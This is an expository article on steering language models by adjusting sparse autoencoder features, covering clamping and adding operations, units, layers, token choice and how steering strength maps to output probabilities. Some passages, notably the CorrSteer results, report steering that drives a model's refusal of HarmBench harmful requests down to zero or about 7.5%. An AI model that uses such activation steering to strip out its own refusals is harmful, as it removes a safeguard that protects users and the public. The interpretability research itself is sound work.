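# Steering language models by adjusting sparse features: how the effect depends on the size of the change

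## Sparse features and what a proportional effect would mean

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by changing a few numbers inside the model while it runs. In the best-known demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet in which one internal feature was set far above its normal level. Anthropic had just published research on the model's inner workings. The feature responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, reports that the steered model's advice on how to spend ten dollars was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and that its love story was about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking the model to name a pet pelican and getting "Golden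 Gate" as the first suggestion.

The demonstration involved no retraining or hidden instruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research behind it, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the bridge feature in a learned dictionary of about 34 million features and held it at ten times the highest value they had recorded for it. They did the same with other features at other settings. With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model answered that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3. With a feature for coding errors at minus five times its maximum, the model responded to code containing a bug with the output that correct code would have given.

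Each of these examples shows one feature at one setting. This shows that the feature has an effect and roughly what the effect is, but not how the effect would change at half or double the setting, including whether it would halve or double too.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer adds something to that vector. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and the MLP layers between them process each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which all layers read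 from and write to but which does no processing itself. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

This makes steering easy to carry out, since every layer already adds a vector to the stream, but it does not make the outcome predictable. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a vector added at one layer changes the input of every later layer, and that those layers process their input non-linearly, mostly because of the MLPs and the normalisation steps that rescale the stream. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that doubling the vector doubles its effect, and whether it does is an empirical question about trained models.

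### Concepts as directions

The reason to hope for such a fact predates transformers. In word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, as though the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. This result is less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on analogies of this kind but under 30% on a larger test set.

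In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) define a representation as linear if each feature has its own direction and if several features together appear as a sum, with each direction multiplied by how active its feature is. A space with a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. In small networks trained on synthetic data, they found that when each feature is rarely active, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. They call this superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature also registers as slight activity in several others when the vector is read.

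### How a sparse autoencoder is built

Under superposition the entries of the vector do not match concepts one by one, and researchers have to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Write $x$ for the model's activation there, at one token. The SAE rewrites it as

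$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature activation, the amount of feature $i$ at this token. The encoder computes that amount:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a second learned vector, the dot product measures how far $x$ points along it, $c_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature therefore sits at exactly zero until the measurement passes a threshold, and rises in a straight line from there. Training adjusts all these vectors to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

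$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total feature activation, weighted by $\lambda$, and so pushes the SAE to explain each token with few features. Each feature's activation is multiplied by $\|d_i\|$, the length of its decoder vector, because otherwise the SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match. Many SAEs instead fix that length at one.

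In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance in the residual stream may therefore lie outside the dictionary, where it can't be adjusted by changing feature coefficients. In the largest of the three dictionaries, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

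Later designs mostly change how the SAE achieves sparsity. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. BatchTopK, as *VFUSE* (2026) describes it, keeps only the largest activations in each batch of data. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation on its own. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models that combines these ideas in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features.

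All of them keep the linear decoder, and steering works through the decoder, so doubling $f_i$ exactly doubles the vector that feature $i$ contributes. The size of the change to the activation is therefore known, whether an experimenter clamps the feature to a chosen value or adds a multiple of $d_i$. The decoder does not determine how the rest of the network responds to that change, and the loss above has no term for the response. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$, regardless of what the model goes on to write.

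### The linear representation hypothesis

People expect more of the vector to mean more of the concept because of the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, conceded that it had conflated the idea that each feature is a single direction with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the second idea was much deeper.

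Olah broke mathematical linearity into two claims. The first, intensity as scaling, is that the length of a feature's vector corresponds to the feature's strength, or perhaps to the model's confidence that it is present. An ambiguous text that is probably about Monday should produce a shorter "Monday" vector than a text that names the day. The second, composition as addition, is that when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. Olah offered both claims tentatively and allowed for exceptions, such as features that are only on or off. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, has since built steering vectors that violate each claim.

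Steering by coefficient relies on the idea that a feature's intensity scales with its activation, but applies it more widely than Olah's wording supports. Olah describes activations that the model produces by itself when it reads text. Steering can set a feature to ten times its recorded maximum, and the later layers had little or no training on anything like that. Intensity could scale perfectly within the natural range but become meaningless beyond it.

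It is also not settled how widely the hypothesis holds even inside that range. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. They think the hypothesis can be tested only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the network's activations, correctly identified whether a disc was black or white only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified discs as "mine" or "yours". The network did represent the discs linearly, but by player rather than by color. Similarly,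 if the effect of steering is not proportional to the size of the change, the network may be non-linear, or the chosen direction may just be slightly wrong.

### Logits, softmax and log-odds

To tell whether an effect is proportional, we need a quantity to measure. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one.

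Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, Yes and No, with logits $a_Y$ and $a_N$. Then

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{a_Y}}{e^{a_Y} + e^{a_N}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{1 - p(\text{Yes})} = a_Y - a_N$$

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of Yes, which with two tokens equals the gap between their logits. For example, the gap might start at −4 and increase by 1 with each unit of the steering coefficient.

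| Steering coefficient | Log-odds of Yes | Probability of Yes | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 points |

If the effect is proportional, the log-odds rise linearly with the size of the change, and the probability follows an S-curve. The slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the log-odds. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so the same small change shifts the probability of an answer by about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1%.

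### Five meanings of "proportional"

Published response curves do not all have the same vertical axis. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, list earlier studies that plotted the probability of single tokens, the difference between two logits, the probability that a concept is present, and the expression of a character trait. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether steering is "linear" while agreeing on all the data. It helps to keep five tests apart, each of them applied to the change from the unsteered model:

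1. Same sign: a positive coefficient moves the behaviour in the intended direction, and a negative one moves it the other way.
2. Monotonic: every increase in the coefficient moves the behaviour further in that direction, by whatever amount.
3. Linear in log-odds: equal steps in the coefficient add equal amounts to the log-odds of the outcome.
4. Linear in probability: equal steps add equal percentage points to the probability of the outcome on a given prompt.
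5. Linear in rate: equal steps add equal percentage points to the share of prompts on which the behaviour occurs.

A monotonic effect always has a consistent sign, but an effect with a consistent sign may not be monotonic, since it can peak and then fall by half without changing sign. The curve in the table is linear in log-odds but not in probability. No curve can stay linear in probability indefinitely, because probability cannot exceed 100%. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the range.

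In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward personas, such as a psychopathic one, using vectors computed from contrasting examples rather than from an SAE. The probability of an answer in character rose about linearly for steering magnitudes between −1 and 1, then levelled off. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-curve when converted to probability. The full S-curve held between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others.

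Theory also supports using log-odds. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if a model has learned the correct log-odds for a concept across contexts, all the steering vectors for that concept are parallel. Lee and colleagues caution that theorems of this type cover only the last layer, and Templeton and colleagues, for example, steered at a middle layer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) argues more practically that the difference between two logits involves no softmax and so probably tracks the activations more closely. The paper fits a straight line to the logit difference and uses the slope to measure "steerability", with a negative slope meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. The slope is a good check on the effect's sign but a poor one on its shape, because a line fitted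 to a curve that bends or dips can still have a clearly positive slope.

With more than two tokens, the log-odds of one token against another can rise linearly with the steering coefficient while the token's probability rises and then falls. Suppose three tokens, *the*, *fog* and *bridge*, have logits of 4, 1 and −2, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. The log-odds of *fog* against *the* rise by 1 per unit. The probability of *fog* is 4.7% at a coefficient of 0, 33% at 3, and 4.7% again at 6, where *bridge* has nearly all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall in this way. Anyone who reports log-odds has to name the alternative, because the log-odds of *fog* against all other tokens rise and fall with its probability.

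Rates are also harder to interpret because prompts differ. A model that always writes its most probable token might, on each of 100 prompts, switch abruptly from No to Yes at some coefficient. The rate of Yes over all 100 prompts then depends only on how those coefficients are spread out. It rises in a straight line if they are evenly spaced and jumps if they are bunched together. An average can therefore be linear even when the response to each prompt is not, and it can keep rising while a minority of prompts move the wrong way. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curves to averages over prompts, and they note that their model describes those averages better than it describes the raw data.

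## How a feature's coefficient is changed

All the common ways of steering a feature add a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream, at a chosen layer and chosen tokens. They differ in how the multiple is set. In the formulas below, $x$ is the activation before the change and $x'$ is the activation after it. The decoder direction $d_i$ has length one, so the size of the multiple is the distance the activation moves.

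### Four operations

The simplest operation adds the same amount at every steered token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Adding requires only the decoder direction. Clamping also requires the encoder, because the distance to a chosen value $v$ depends on the feature's present activation:

$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Multiplying scales the feature by a factor $m$ wherever it is already active:

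$$x' = x + (m - 1)\, f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Ablating takes the feature's contribution out:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Ablating a feature to zero is the same as clamping it to zero or multiplying it by zero. Ablating it to its average activation is the same as clamping it with $v$ set to that average.

Suppose a feature reads 1.2 at one token and 0 at the next, and its average over a large text sample is 0.1. The operations then move the activation along $d_i$ by these distances:

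| Operation | Token where the feature reads 1.2 | Token where it reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Clamp to 7.5 | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| Triple | +2.4 | 0 |
| Ablate to zero | −1.2 | 0 |
| Ablate to the average | −1.1 | +0.1 |

Tripling has no effect at the second token because the feature's reading there is zero. Multiplication can amplify a concept that the text already contains but can't introduce one. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore chose an additive method to switch on features for step-by-step reasoning in models that were answering directly. To suppress such features, they computed what 25 of them contributed to the residual stream and subtracted $s$ times that contribution. This is the same as multiplying each feature's reading by $1 - s$, so with $s = 2$ a reading of 1.2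 would become −1.2.

Adding a number to a feature's coefficient gives the same result as clamping the coefficient to that number when the coefficient starts at zero, as it does on almost every token for a sparse feature. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude using an Eiffel Tower feature in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. That feature was active on 0.007% of tokens in the sample text, with a highest recorded value of 4.77. On ordinary text, the two operations would therefore differ at about 7 tokens in 100,000.

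Adding to a feature's coefficient and clamping it start to give different results once steering changes what the model writes. Steering a single layer doesn't change the layers below it, so it can affect the feature's value on arrival at that layer only through the text the model has already written. After the model writes "Eiffel", for example, the feature may have a value of 4.7 before the adjustment. Adding 7.5 brings it to 12.2, while clamping holds it at 7.5. In Louapre's replication, clamping worked better than adding.

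### Clamping step by step

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet as follows:

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the activation $x$ at a token.
2. Encode and decode $x$ with the SAE to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and keep the error $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Replace $f_i(x)$ with the chosen value $v$, leave every other feature activation as it is, and decode again.
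4. Add the error from step 2 to the new reconstruction.
5. Pass the result to the next layer, and do the same at every token position for every input.

The decoder is linear, so step 3 changes the reconstruction by exactly $(v - f_i(x))\,d_i$. Adding the error back gives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the short formula for clamping given above. Without step 4, the later layers would lose everything the dictionary doesn't capture, even if $v$ equalled the feature's present value. Any change in the output would then mix the effect of the feature with the damage from a poor reconstruction. With the error restored, clamping a feature to its present value changes nothing.

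The value $v$ can also be negative, as it was for the coding-error feature, because the decoder will multiply $d_i$ by any number.

He and colleagues also keep the SAE's error, but they intervene one step earlier, on the encoder's measurement $a_i = e_i \cdot x + c_i$ before the SAE sets low values to zero. They raise $a_i$ by a chosen amount, apply the SAE's activation function, decode, and add to $x$ only the difference between the steered and unsteered reconstructions. This makes the change in the feature's activation harder to predict. If $a_i$ is −3 in a ReLU SAE, raising it by 3 has no effect, and raising it by 5 increases the activation by only 2. In a JumpReLU SAE, the activation stays at zero until $a_i$ passes the feature's threshold, then jumps to the threshold value. A response curve plotted against the amount added to $a_i$ can therefore start with a flat stretch caused by the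 encoder, not by how the language model responds.

### What the SAE reads afterwards

An experimenter who clamps a feature to 7.5 and then runs the SAE on the steered activation will usually not read 7.5. The encoder measures along its own vector $e_i$, not along $d_i$. If the steering moves the activation by a distance $\delta$, the measurement for any feature $j$ changes from $a_j$ to

$$a_j' = a_j + \delta\, (e_j \cdot d_i)$$

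When the steered feature is measured again, it has the value that was set only if $e_i \cdot d_i$ equals one and the feature was already active. The training loss does not enforce either condition. Suppose $e_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.8 and the feature is clamped to 7.5. At the token where the feature read 1.2, clamping moved the activation by 6.3, so the new reading is $1.2 + 0.8 \times 6.3 = 6.2$. At the next token the feature read 0, which could be a measurement of −2 cut off at zero. In that case, the push of 7.5 raises the reading only to $-2 + 0.8 \times 7.5 = 4$.

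Interference also changes the readings of other features. A feature with $e_j \cdot d_i = 0.3$ and a measurement of −1 would switch on with a value of 1.25, although nobody set it. Clamping fixes the multiple of $d_i$ that the SAE writes into the stream, but does not quite fix how much of the concept an observer or a later layer would detect there.

The encoder's activation values, which clamping and ablation start from, are also biased. Templeton and colleagues note that the sparsity penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that the encoder systematically underestimates the activations of active features. If a feature's true contribution is 1.5 and the encoder's value is 1.2, ablation removes 1.2, and the other 0.3 stays in the error term, which the procedure deliberately leaves unchanged. A weak effect from ablation can therefore mean that the feature matters little or that part of it is still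 present.

### Units

A coefficient of 5 can mean very different things. Some papers report the raw distance along a unit-length decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues count in multiples of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data. Other possible units are the standard deviation of the feature's activation and the length of the residual stream vector at the steered layer. To convert a coefficient $k$ into a raw distance, multiply it by the unit:

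$$\alpha = k\, f_{\max}, \qquad \alpha = k\, \sigma_i, \qquad \alpha = k\, \|x\|$$

Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature has a maximum value of 4.77, and the activation vectors at its layer have a norm of about 15. Its standard deviation isn't published, but the feature is active on 0.007% of tokens. If its value is usually about 3 when active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.025.

| Unit | Raw distance for a coefficient of 5 | Raw distance of 7.5 in this unit |
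|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 | 7.5 |
| Maximum activation | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation over all tokens | 0.13 | 300 |
| Length of the residual stream | 75 | 0.5 |

The largest and smallest entries in the middle column differ by a factor of about 600. The standard deviation is the easiest of these units to misread, because a rare feature is zero on nearly all tokens, which makes its standard deviation over all tokens tiny. The standard deviation over active tokens alone could easily be 40 times larger, so a paper that uses this unit has to specify which tokens it included. The maximum has a milder version of this problem, since a larger text sample can raise it but not lower it.

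No single unit makes studies comparable. Templeton and colleagues typically steered Claude 3 Sonnet with values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation. Louapre found that Llama almost always produced gibberish above a raw coefficient of 20, which is less than five times the maximum for the Eiffel Tower feature (24), and could not explain why Claude tolerated so much more. Part of the reason may be that ten times the maximum is a smaller fraction of the residual stream in Claude than in Llama. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company has not published the model's size and left the units off some of its plots.

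Other studies use different units. He and colleagues measure the increase in $a_i$ in multiples of its average absolute value, and their settings range from 15 for Llama 3.1 8B to 70 for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. These settings can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 10, which is a multiple of the maximum. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) uses raw weights of 200 to 600 on Google's Gemma 2 models, which are hard to interpret without knowing the length of Gemma's activations.

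Xie also usually rescales the steered activation to its original length, which breaks the link between coefficient and distance. If $x$ is perpendicular to $d_i$, the component along $d_i$ after rescaling is

$$\frac{\alpha\, \|x\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \alpha^2}}$$

For an activation of length 15, a coefficient of 15 gives a component of 10.6, and a coefficient of 30 gives 13.4. No coefficient can push it past 15. The rest of the activation shrinks to 71% of its original size at a coefficient of 15 and to 45% at 30. With rescaling, a larger coefficient therefore erases more of everything else the model had represented at that token. An effect may level off under this method for purely geometrical reasons.

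### Which layer

An SAE is trained on a particular layer, so the available SAEs limit the choice of layer. Templeton et al. used the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. According to Louapre, features in early layers mostly respond to particular input tokens, and features in late layers activate when the model is about to write particular tokens. Louapre therefore also chose the middle, layer 15 of 32, where only one feature clearly represented the Eiffel Tower. Xie steered about four-fifths of the way through, at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model and layer 31 of the larger one. He et al. used a validation set to choose middle to late layers, such as layer 19 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 in Llama 3.3 70B.

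A raw coefficient's size relative to the activation also depends on the layer. Louapre found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the activations grows roughly in proportion to the layer number. A push of 7.5 is two and a half times the activation's length at layer 3, about half at layer 15, and 28% at layer 27. When layers are compared at the same raw coefficient, an early layer may therefore look fragile only because the push was larger relative to its activations.

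### Which tokens

Templeton and colleagues steered every token of the prompt and the answer. Steering the prompt changes how the model represents the question, and attention carries that change to every token of the answer. Many experimenters don't steer the prompt. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) steers from the last token of the prompt to the end of the answer. It includes the last prompt token because the model computes the first word of its answer from the residual stream at that position.

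He and colleagues steer only the first generation step. This can affect the rest of the output because the model generates each token based on the previous ones. On school mathematics problems that the prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to answer directly, the most probable first tokens were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16. After steering, the most probable first token was "Let", which tends to begin an explanation. He and colleagues then steered later steps instead. With one feature, the gain in accuracy fell sharply after the first step and soon almost vanished, while with ten features it faded gradually. The gain shrank partly because some direct answers end after about three tokens, which leaves nothing to steer.

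Xie takes a middle course and lets the strength decay. Constant steering had produced output such as "Since Since Since", so Xie made the coefficient depend on the number $t$ of tokens already generated:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

The rate $\omega$ and the exponent $k$ control how fast the coefficient falls. For mathematics problems, Xie used base weights of 600 and 400 with an exponent of 3 or 4, and reports that the coefficient reached about 1 after eight or nine steps. The paper labels these weights $\omega$, but they fit the reported decrease only if they are values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 600$, $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, the coefficient is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second, 22 at the third and 0.8 at the ninth, which in practice is close to steering only the first few tokens.

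Gating keeps the strength fixed and decides at each token whether to steer at all. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write this as

$$x_t' = x_t + m_t\, \alpha\, d$$

where $m_t$ is 0 or 1 and $d$ is a unit vector built from the decoder directions of several features. A budget fixes the share of tokens that a gate may steer. The simpler of their two gates measures how far each activation already points in the intended direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. Their other gate, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account and steers with probability

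$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar{e}_t$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is the token's shortfall from a target alignment, $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ weight the two. The base rate $p_0$ is tuned to the budget. The shortfall is in standard deviations, but these describe the alignment reading, and the steering strength $\alpha$ has a separate scale. A proof that this feedback loop is stable assumes that each push raises the next token's alignment by a fixed amount on average, so it presupposes a proportional response and can't serve as evidence for one.

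Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they steered away from toxic text or toward fear or sadness. For fear and sadness, CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. When steering the fewest tokens, the gates had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random. The effect therefore depends on which tokens are steered and isn't proportional to their number, so the total amount of steering (the coefficient multiplied by the number of steered tokens) predicts it poorly.

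### Taking the coefficient from data

Most of the coefficients above come from trial and error. Cho and colleagues calculate theirs. Their method, CorrSteer, runs the model on a few thousand examples of a task, records the SAE activations while it generates answers, and computes for each feature the correlation between its activation and success on the task. It then selects the features with the highest positive correlation and sets each coefficient to the feature's mean activation over the $N_+$ successful examples:

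$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{j\,:\,\text{success}} f_{i,j}$$

The coefficient therefore depends on each feature's natural scale. In a test of social bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a feature for neutrality in discourse had a coefficient of 0.26, and one for expressions of belief had a coefficient of 1.15.

An answer has many tokens, so $f_{i,j}$ must summarise many activations in one number. Cho and colleagues normally use the highest activation, which makes $\alpha_i$ an average of peaks. The method adds $\alpha_i$ at every generated token, so the feature's total activation over the answer is larger than in any natural answer. For long mathematical solutions, these coefficients were too large for stable steering, so Cho and colleagues used the average over tokens instead. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, averaging over tokens reduced the refusal rate to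 zero.

Coefficients of this size seem to conflict with what Templeton and colleagues found, which was that they usually had to push a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting effects. They suspected this was because they changed only one feature, whereas several related features are active together in natural text. CorrSteer's results fit that explanation. Gemma 2 2B refused 46.6% of the harmful requests when a single feature was steered at its calculated coefficient, the same share as without steering. It refused about 74%, averaged over five runs, when one feature was steered in each layer.

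Cho and colleagues also multiplied all the calculated coefficients by a common scale in one of those runs, and counted refusals of harmful requests and of safe requests from another test set, XSTest:

| Scale | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% |

They regard a scale of 1 as the best compromise because raising it to 1.5 does not improve results on harmful requests. The case for 1 over 0.5 is weaker, since going from 0.5 to 1 adds about 6 points of justified refusals and 12 points of unjustified ones. The rule finds a coefficient of the right order of magnitude without a search, but the model collapses at twice that coefficient.

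## From coefficient to output: what theory predicts

### If the later layers were linear

Suppose every step after the steered layer simply multiplied its input by a fixed matrix. One combined matrix could then replace all of them, with a row $w_z$ for each token $z$ in the vocabulary. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation $x$ would change the logit of token $z$ to

$$\ell_z(\alpha) = w_z \cdot (x + \alpha d) = \ell_z(0) + \alpha\, M_z, \qquad M_z = w_z \cdot d$$

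Each logit changes linearly with the steering coefficient, with its own slope $M_z$. The log-odds of one token against another also change linearly, with a slope equal to the difference between the two tokens' slopes.

If one of two possible answers to a question starts with a probability of 0.05, and each unit of steering adds 1 to that answer's log-odds, then each unit multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.72.

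| Steering coefficient | Odds | Probability | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.05 | |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The third unit raises the probability about three times as much as the first, although the mechanism is linear. At a coefficient of zero, the probability rises by 0.0475 per unit, so a straight line from there would predict 0.34 after six units, but the probability reaches 0.96.

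The effect also depends on the answer's initial probability. An answer that starts at 0.1% reaches only 2% after three units and needs 6.9 units to reach 50%. An experimenter who tried coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 7 might mistakenly conclude that the feature has a threshold.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

With a whole vocabulary instead of two answers, many tokens compete for probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed this case in a model simple enough for proofs. Its vocabulary is divided into separate concepts of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. All tokens in a context come from one concept, and the next token is more likely to come from that concept than from another. The model has no attention or MLP layers. It stores one vector per context, which training can set freely, and a matrix turns that vector into logits. They assume perfect training,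 so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

The steering vector is a difference of means: the average vector over $q$ contexts that show the target concept, minus the average over $q$ contexts that don't. Call the two sets $P$ and $N$. The slope of a token then depends only on the data:

$$M_z = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i)$$

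A token has a high slope if it is much more probable after contexts with the concept than after contexts without it. Steering multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M_z}$ and rescales so that the total is one. The rate of change is

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M_z - \bar{M}_\alpha\big)$$

where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

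A token therefore gains probability only while its slope is above the average. Increasing the coefficient moves probability toward tokens with higher slopes, which raises the average until it exceeds every slope except the highest. In the earlier example with *the*, *fog* and *bridge*, the slopes were 0, 1 and 2. The average starts at 0.05 and reaches 1 at a coefficient of 3, which is where the probability of *fog* peaks.

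In this setting, every token of the target concept has a positive slope, and every other token has a slope of zero or less. The average slope overtakes the off-target tokens' slopes first, so their probabilities peak at lower coefficients than those of the target tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a sweet spot, a range of coefficients where the target tokens are more likely than the others but the model hasn't yet put nearly all its probability on a few of them. The peaks occur at different coefficients in different contexts, so the best coefficient depends on the prompt.

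The probability of an individual target token can fall while the concept's total probability keeps rising. The log-odds of the concept rise at a rate equal to the average slope of the tokens inside the concept minus the average slope of those outside it. This difference is always positive for the target, so the concept's total probability follows an S-curve. The curve may differ from the logistic curve in the table, because the difference changes as probability shifts among tokens. An S-shaped plot is therefore only weak evidence that the log-odds are linear.

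A concept that contains none of the highest-slope or lowest-slope tokens loses all its probability at both extremes of the steering coefficient. The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the limit in its theorem is zero.

The last theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next, which is the loss that language models train on. For small coefficients, steering raises it by

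$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the slopes in that context. The formula has no term in $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small coefficient thus doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the damage, which is a good argument for gentle steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. That holds for average loss on the training data but not for every task: He and colleagues raised accuracy on mathematics problems by steering.

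### The check on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the same patterns in eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine, with vectors averaged over 500 generated texts on each side.

The theory matched the results well for single tokens. Of the eight most probable next tokens at a very high coefficient, most had risen and then fallen in probability as the coefficient increased, while a few kept rising. Steering toward joy produced tokens such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The theory also predicts that the tokens with the most extreme slopes will dominate at high coefficients. This was true when steering at the final layer, where only the unembedding remains, but generally not at middle layers. The rise and fall seems to persist through the later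 layers, but the slopes computed at the steered layer don't reliably identify which tokens will dominate.

To measure whole concepts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each coefficient and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped. In the appendix, they more cautiously call the prediction "partially verified (more often true than false)" and report erratic curves for early layers and less consistent ones for Llama 2. Any word linked to the concept was enough for a yes, even if the text made no sense, so the high scores at the top of these curves may come from incoherent text.

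Some response curves rose, dipped and rose again. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction with counterexamples removed most of that early rise. A bend in a response curve can therefore come from how the output is scored.

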